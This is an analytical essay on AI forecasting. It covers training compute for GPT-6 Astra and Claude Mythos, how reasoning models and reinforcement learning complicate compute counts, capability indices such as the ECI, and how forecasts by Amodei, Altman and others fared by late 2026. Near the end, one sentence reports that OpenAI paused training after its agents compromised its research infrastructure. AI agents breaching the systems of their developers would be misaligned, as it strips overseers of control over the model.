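Other developers also held back on compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. According to the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

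Smaller models are cheaper to run. According to tmychow, GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least comparably. Their developers had improved them with better data late in training, examples written by other models, and feedback from people and AI.

The largest runs grew about 5x a year throughout the period, but they weren't producing the best models. At that rate, a model trained two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used more than 50 times as much compute. A forecaster who assumed the leading products followed this trend would have overestimated their compute by a factor of nearly 20 or more.

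### The prediction about GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute for reasoning was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and tripling it after that would mean tripling a large part of the total compute budget. Epoch AI thought this growth could last little more than a year. It also expected OpenAI to have many more chips by then.

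tmychow expected larger pretraining runs to return for a different reason. A model that reasons at length is expensive to use, and at some point it becomes cheaper to run a larger model that needs fewer steps.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model's training run was the company's largest so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If "largest" refers to computation, the run exceeded that of GPT-4.5, which was also an OpenAI model, and Epoch AI's prediction was right. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU rules, states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, so it wasn't an older model with more post-training.

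The same document doesn't give a FLOP total. It lists the text data as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest option on the form. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion in 2024, so this gives little idea of the dataset's size.

The number of chips allows a rough estimate of the computing power used. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of full speed for three months, they did between 8 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A six-month run would double those figures.

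That is roughly 40 to 75 times GPT-4's compute for the three-month run. The rule would have given GPT-6 about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 100 times this estimate. GPT-6's compute is closer to what the rule gave for GPT-5. It is also a bit behind the general trend, since growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

You's 2025 estimate was that no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would appear until 2027. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining may have reached that scale a few months earlier, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it divided the compute between pretraining and post-training.

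### Did the 2026 models bring a jump?

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has 162, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals three to four months of progress at that rate.

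The average hides large differences between tasks. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
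| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Some of the gains are small because a model that scores 94.6% has little room to improve, but that doesn't explain the small gains on LifeSciBench and DeepSWE. The large gains don't necessarily come from pretraining, because OpenAI also trained the model specifically for professional software and computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, as tmychow expected of a larger model, though post-training could also have caused this.

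As with GPT-4.5, the comparison is with a recent model that already included many improvements. Someone who went straight from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would have noticed a much bigger change, but couldn't have told how much of it came from the larger run.

Anthropic's models offer a better comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't publish how much compute it used for training. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's progress, speculates from Anthropic's total supply of chips that training used around 10^27 FLOP, and attributes much of the gain to larger or better pretraining. It also cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models.

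Anthropic measured its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index, where its earlier models had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, according to company figures quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a larger pretraining run can bring a distinct jump. Both models came from one company within a short time, and the one in the older tier stayed close to the old trend. But better data or methods might explain part of the difference, and the compute figure is a guess. The jump was also far smaller than a GPT generation, with a gain of five months compared with the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Progress might return to a slower pace, according to the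 analysis.

The later models add little evidence about scaling forecasts. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, its most capable at the time, so they count as a single case. Neither that model nor Google's Gemini 4 has a firm public compute figure, and a high score doesn't show how much a model's size contributed when the size is unknown.

### A tenfold step

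GPT-4.5's poor reception was not enough to show that scaling was dead. Transformer recounts that it seemed to support headlines that had said so a few months earlier, in the autumn of 2024. But the model used only about ten times GPT-4's compute. For that increase, the scaling law predicted about half the fall in loss of a full generation, and the rule predicted only half a generation's improvement. GPT-4.5 was also expensive, and customers could already buy cheaper models that were better at programming, so its reception reflected what they wanted for their money at least as much as what pretraining could do.

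By late 2026 OpenAI may have come close to a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4. But it had also changed its data, its post-training and the way its models reason, so comparing GPT-6 with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of compute. A proper test would be to train two models by the same method, one with 100 times the compute of the other, and compare them before any post-training.

Developers increasingly have enough computing power for a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could do that many each month. At 20 a month, the larger run would take five months. Lee expected Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about two weeks. The next hundredfold step, to the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that GPT-6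 would need under the rule, is harder. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a run of about that size would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity the most likely constraint.

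## Reasoning models and the meaning of training compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Developers build such models by training a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task. The developer then adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at solving problems with the same amount of reasoning. It also learns to make good use of much longer reasoning, which takes more computation each time someone asks it a question.

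In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analyses two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. In one, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning. In the other, the score rose as the model used more test-time compute, the computation it does while answering. Neither gain needed a much larger training run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

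The reasoning model o1 gained a lot of ability from a slightly larger training run. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts that a capability needs X FLOP of training, because they are assuming that ability depends mainly on the size of the run. RL has since become a large part of training at some companies, so forecasters also have to decide which computation to count.

### One model, several totals

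Consider a hypothetical reasoning model with 250 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of pretraining text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, pretraining takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of the computation might look like this:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested about this ratio. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, RL took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).
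- **Synthetic data.** A larger model, with 2 trillion parameters, writes 5 trillion tokens of the training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **Experiments.** These take nine times as much compute as the final run, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about the same.
- **Answers.** The model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per task, which takes 5 × 10^15 FLOP.

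The compute for one answer is less than a ten-billionth of the final training run, so adding it to the training total makes practically no difference. To account for it, a forecaster has to estimate how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Suppose a similar model without reasoning writes 500 tokens per task, a twentieth as many as the reasoning model. Ord cites estimates that 1,000x more test-time compute can replace 100x more training compute. At that rate, writing 20 times as many tokens is equivalent to 7.4x more training compute, or about 12x at the rate Jones measured in the board game Hex.

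| What the forecaster counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? | Above 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| All final-run training | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus experiments | 1.2 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| Final-run training, with test-time compute converted at Ord's rate | 9 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Final-run training, with test-time compute converted at the Hex rate | 1.5 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

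Suppose someone had forecast that 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a certain capability, and this model lacks it. If only pretraining compute counts, nobody has reached the threshold and the forecast is still open. Under every other way of counting, the forecast has failed. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, whether the forecast has failed would depend on whether compute used for experiments is included, or on an exchange rate between types of compute that was estimated from a board game.

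Still more compute could be counted. Epoch AI has asked whether a model's total should include the training of any larger model that generated its data. If that training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, including it would more than triple the hypothetical model's total with synthetic data. And if users gave the hypothetical model a billion tasks a day, answering them would use as much compute every 24 days as the whole final training run.

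Outsiders can't always apply even a clear rule. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used only about 10% more training compute than Grok 3. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and xAI then used as much compute for RL, the total would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, not the estimated 5 × 10^26. Either Grok 4 had less pretraining than Grok 3, or the estimate is too low, or the chart is misleading.

### How much pretraining reasoning can replace

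Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth.

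The gain varied with the task. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. It helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photo was taken. RL works best on tasks with easily checked answers, and most benchmarks are made of such tasks, so the 10x estimate may be too high for ordinary work.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. It assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. With extended thinking turned off, the newer model still achieved roughly half of the gain. But it also wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so training alone probably accounts for less than half of the gain.

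Other uses of test-time compute can have effects of similar size. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes letting a small Llama model consult passages from text much like its training data, and combining several of its answers. On the MMLU exam questions, the two methods together matched the effect of at least 11x more pretraining.

Ord's estimate of the returns to RL is much less encouraging. In OpenAI's graphs, 100x more test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100x more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000x to match the gain from 100x more test-time compute. Later models fit this pattern. The reasoning model o3 was trained with about ten times o1's RL compute and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

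He then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump between GPT generations. That jump is equivalent to 100x more pretraining compute or, by the estimates he cites, 1,000x more test-time compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute, so it would take 1,000,000x more RL compute. He thought companies had already scaled RL by about that much by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute, because RL started from almost nothing. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and another millionfold increase is out of reach.

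The millionfold figure is less certain than the 10,000x. Jones is one of Ord's two sources for the 1,000x, but Jones's rate for Hex gives only about 250x. Doubling the orders of magnitude gives about 60,000x. That would still be unaffordable, so Ord's practical conclusion holds.

Readers of the essay's online version, *How well does RL scale*, raised two further objections. One pointed out that if models simply learned less per FLOP from RL than from pretraining, the RL curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Longer answers could cause this. During RL, answers from DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so each attempt used more compute but was still only marked right or wrong. This reader expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, rather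 than three times as many, so a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Another reader argued that extra thinking time raises a model's score only up to a plateau, and that the purpose of RL is to raise the plateau. Ord answered that users still have to pay for longer reasoning to get most of the benefit. Both points seem right, so Ord's 10,000x exchange rate applies only to problems that a model could already solve given enough time. For harder problems, no amount of test-time compute can replace the missing training.

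Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs, and that better RL methods can more than double the slope. If OpenAI's slope doubled, 100x more RL would help as much as 100x more test-time compute, eliminating the disadvantage Ord found for RL. The evidence for steeper slopes comes from much smaller training runs than OpenAI's, so it shows that OpenAI's slope could change but doesn't establish what it is now.

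### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

That evidence comes from Khatri's group, which spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the success rate on new mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Unlike the limit in pretraining laws, A depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

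If a capability requires a success rate of 0.55, a finite amount of RL compute would be enough with the more precise arithmetic, but no amount would be enough with the less precise version. Anyone forecasting how much RL compute a capability needs therefore has to specify a training method, or at least assume a good one.

Predictions from these curves also extend over a smaller range of compute than those from pretraining laws. Khatri's group accurately predicted a run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. By contrast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold range of compute.

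Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its results after RL very well, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same RL compute, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

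RL compute therefore can't be converted into pretraining compute at a fixed rate. But Shen's group also estimated the best way to divide a compute budget between the two, and RL's share rose only from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew. If something similar holds for frontier models, and developers stay near the best split, the sum of the two is a reasonable measure of training. The group's largest budgets were around 10^21 FLOP, so applying this result to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

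Test-time compute is harder to include in the sum because it changes which model a developer should train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers models that try each problem several times. Training takes 6ND FLOPs, and k attempts take 2Nk FLOPs per token, so a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts with the same inference compute. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of getting at least one right answer in 20 independent attempts.

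In these tests, training a much smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla results recommend worked best. The tests covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which answer is right. Still, two developers with the same training budget should build different models if their users will pay for different amounts of computing per question.

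### Scoring forecasts that predate reasoning models

When judging an old forecast tied to compute, a judge can score it as its author worded it, treat reasoning as algorithmic progress, or declare the question void.

Forecasts are easiest to refute when we score them by their original wording. If a forecast specified "training compute", that includes reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model that reaches the capability with far less training compute then shows that the forecast requirement was too high. The rule of thumb about GPT generations does badly by this standard, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 without a hundredfold increase in training compute. Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast is safer, because they gave an upper limit and reasoning can only help developers stay below it.

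Aschenbrenner's forecast is also clear enough to score directly. He left "unhobbling" out of his five orders of magnitude, so a judge shouldn't add the gains from reasoning to that total afterwards.

Cotra's text supports treating reasoning as algorithmic progress. She stated her compute requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms and expected them to fall as methods improved. She also counted the training of AlphaStar, which learned largely by RL, so RL compute belongs in her totals. Davidson's model also allows longer computation at answer time to make up for a smaller training run. Anyone judging his forecast should convert test-time compute into training compute at the rate he assumed.

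This ruling protects the compute requirement, but other parts of the forecast can still be refuted. Cotra expected algorithms to improve 1.2x to 1.4x a year, so a tenfold gain would take 7 to 13 years. On some benchmarks, reasoning models produced a gain that large in one step, which counts against her rate. The ruling makes a forecast impossible to refute only if the author never gave a rate or a defender changes the rate after each surprise.

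Counting the gains from reasoning as algorithmic progress also hides a cost. Algorithmic progress normally makes a capability cheaper, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking. Epoch AI replies that such costs fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Even so, estimates of algorithmic progress are comparable only if they assume the same amount of test-time compute.

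Voiding a question is fair when the wording leaves the count open and reasonable counts give different answers. But it removes the forecast from the record, and forecasters will be more eager to void their misses than their successes. A judge can limit this by working out the verdict under every reasonable count and voiding the question only if the verdict changes. That would void few of the long-range forecasts. The highest total in the table is 25 times the lowest, which is enough to change the verdict for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP but hardly affects Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34.

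### Measuring capability instead

Forecasters can avoid the counting problem by predicting a capability score. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models that haven't all taken the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the approach from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

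C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, and since November 2026 it has used a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty better. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that rise would take about one year on ARC-AGI and two and a half on WeirdML.

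The index uses no information about compute or dates, so a gain counts the same whether it came from pretraining, RL or longer answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 16 points more than GPT-5 scored about 13 months earlier. Progress on the index therefore hadn't slowed by September 2026, although Ord had expected compute to contribute less. The score doesn't show whether he was right about compute, because better data and methods may have compensated for a smaller contribution from it.

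Epoch AI calls a value on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) "an abstract number" on its own. Nobody knows which score would mean that a model can do a researcher's job. Even the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A single scale also can't rank people and models together. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models do the reverse. It uses four scales instead.

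Some forecasters want to keep effective compute and define it through a capability index. They need a measure of capability anyway to judge when two models perform equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, builds its capability scale without compute data, then uses the scale to estimate algorithmic progress. Because the scale is built independently of compute, forecasters can learn something if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

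It is circular to infer a model's effective compute from its index score and then use that effective compute to explain the score, because no result could contradict the explanation. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 10x a year while the index rises 14 points a year, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra represent a 14-fold increase. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects the usual estimates, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a different index and gets a far higher rate. With that rate and training compute growing 5x a year, the same 16 points represent an increase of nearly 700x.

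The nonprofit evaluator METR calculates a model's time horizon by measuring how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours is easier to picture than an ECI of 160, but it depends on which tasks the testers choose and how much test-time compute they allow. It can also lead to the same circularity. A forecaster might guess which horizon amounts to automating research, use past horizons to estimate the compute needed to reach it, and then cite rising horizons as evidence for that estimate without testing the guess about research.

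A test requires a prediction about something outside the data used to build the scale, such as whether AI can complete a particular research project without help. The prediction should also include a price. In an example from Epoch AI, copying a complex website costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, and $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline. Without a stated price, two forecasters who disagreed by two years could both claim to have named the right date.

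## Dates given by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies also give dates for advanced AI, and these reach a much wider audience than Cotra's or Davidson's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his on scaling. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he recalled that he and his future co-founders had measured scaling trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would continue at costs of up to $10 billion.

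None of the forecasts in the table includes an amount of compute, so anyone judging them can use only their dates and wording.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | June to September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Didn't happen, but he only said "may" |
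| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Probably met, on OpenAI's definition |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet due, looks likely to miss |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2025 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Not yet due |
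| Jack Clark (Anthropic), May 2026 | At least a 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition of "powerful AI" from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. It would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, and could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

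In the 2024 essay, Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, according to Fast Company (2024). In a submission to the US government's science office on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but on the web page announcing the submission it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If they haven't emerged by the spring of 2027, the web page's forecast will have failed, but the submission's statement won't have been refuted, because it described only a possibility. Both use a definition that is easier to meet than the essay's, because it doesn't require millions of copies or superhuman speed.

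Also in March 2025, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners was two, three or "maybe four years" away, and said he was 70% or 80% confident. That puts it between 2027 and 2029, so Anthropic had no single forecast date even that month.

Amodei has since given later dates. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called it likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. The earliest date had moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027, and the predicted wait was still a year or two. Anthropic now says on its policy page that it expects powerful AI "in the next few years". However, Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that 2026 or 2027 was a hunch and that he wouldn't be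 surprised to be wrong by a year or two (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

AI already meets part of the definition, since it has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But in June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei argued in September for slowing down before models "reach critical levels of capability", which suggests he thought they hadn't reached them. In Epoch AI's November test, even the best model fell short of the standard the institute sets for its own staff. The web page's forecast therefore looks likely to be wrong, although a few months remain.

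### Who writes 90% of the code

At the March 2025 event, Amodei also said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, checked the claim about seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The author charitably assumed that Amodei meant only Anthropic. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, the author estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, would bring AI's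 share of the company's code closer to 90%.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that Claude had written all of his recent code. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the share above 90%.

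| What has to reach 90% | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Yes | Yes |
| Merged code across Anthropic | No, about 50% | More than 80% in May, above 90% according to Rao |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Perhaps | Probably |
| Code written with some help from Claude Code, across Anthropic's teams | No figure | 70% to 90% in January |
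| Code at software companies generally | No | No evidence that it has |
| Whole programming tasks, without human help | No | No |

The figures for code written with Claude Code's help come from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*. They don't show how much of that code a person wrote.

Amodei's own assessment depended on which of these he meant. In the autumn of 2025 he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked about all of the company's code, he limited the claim to many teams. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places". On the most natural charitable reading, which counts merged code across the company, he was right about the direction but his date was at least several months too early.

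Redwood's author didn't treat this as a disaster. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he was giving his forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months and a 35% chance of not doing so. Someone who gave 80% to its not coming true put about 2.3 times as much probability on the actual outcome. That is a modest loss for Amodei, and the author was more troubled that he hadn't clearly admitted it. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, was harsher in *2025 in AI predictions*. She marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure. But Amodei was talking about code, so it seems fairer to judge his forecast by lines of code and give him no credit for anything beyond them.

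Amodei agrees that lines are a weak test. He described a series of steps to Patel:

- AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them.
- AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, then all of them.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Each step is a much bigger change than the one before, and people had mistaken his forecast about lines for one about jobs.

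Productivity estimates also vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In February, Amodei had guessed that coding models made the company's work as a whole 15% to 20% faster.

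In January 2026 he also said at Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. In February he told Patel it would take one to two years. The two statements could be compatible, because he was nearly certain of the second and offered the first only as a possibility. The twelve months he gave at Davos end in January 2027, and OpenAI's data from the summer suggest that AI still needed a lot of help.

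### OpenAI's automated research intern

Altman announced in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that "AI researcher" meant a machine, not a person who researches AI. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both goals. The goals were stated as targets, without probabilities.

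In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

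That is less demanding than the system described in the spring by AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. That system would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI may not have made its goal easier, though. It had separately forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and the article could have confused that forecast with the goal for the intern.

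Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure can also include whole days an agent spent on something that failed.

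Researchers were running more experiments each, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also had much more computing power. The result most relevant to the definition is that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gave no comparable figure in its text for tasks lasting days. It used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Leaving those sessions out would make the success rates too high if they failed more often than the rest.

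Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, because the definition allows for human direction and people correct human interns too. The bigger problem is that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result, as Gear Live complained in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026).

Outside evidence is indirect. METR had already found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours, or two working days, and time horizons have lengthened since, so OpenAI's claim about tasks lasting a few days is plausible, at least for well-defined ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, was among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard in November, but a good human intern might also fall short of it. OpenAI therefore probably met the goal as it defined it in September. There is no proof that it has the more independent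 system described in the spring.

The same problem could come up in March 2028. In September OpenAI said the automated researcher "can work under human supervision", but didn't specify how much supervision. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote in 2026, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. If people still choose them in 2028, OpenAI could say it has met the goal and critics could dispute that. OpenAI may also choose to go more slowly. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

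### Musk's dates and the later ones

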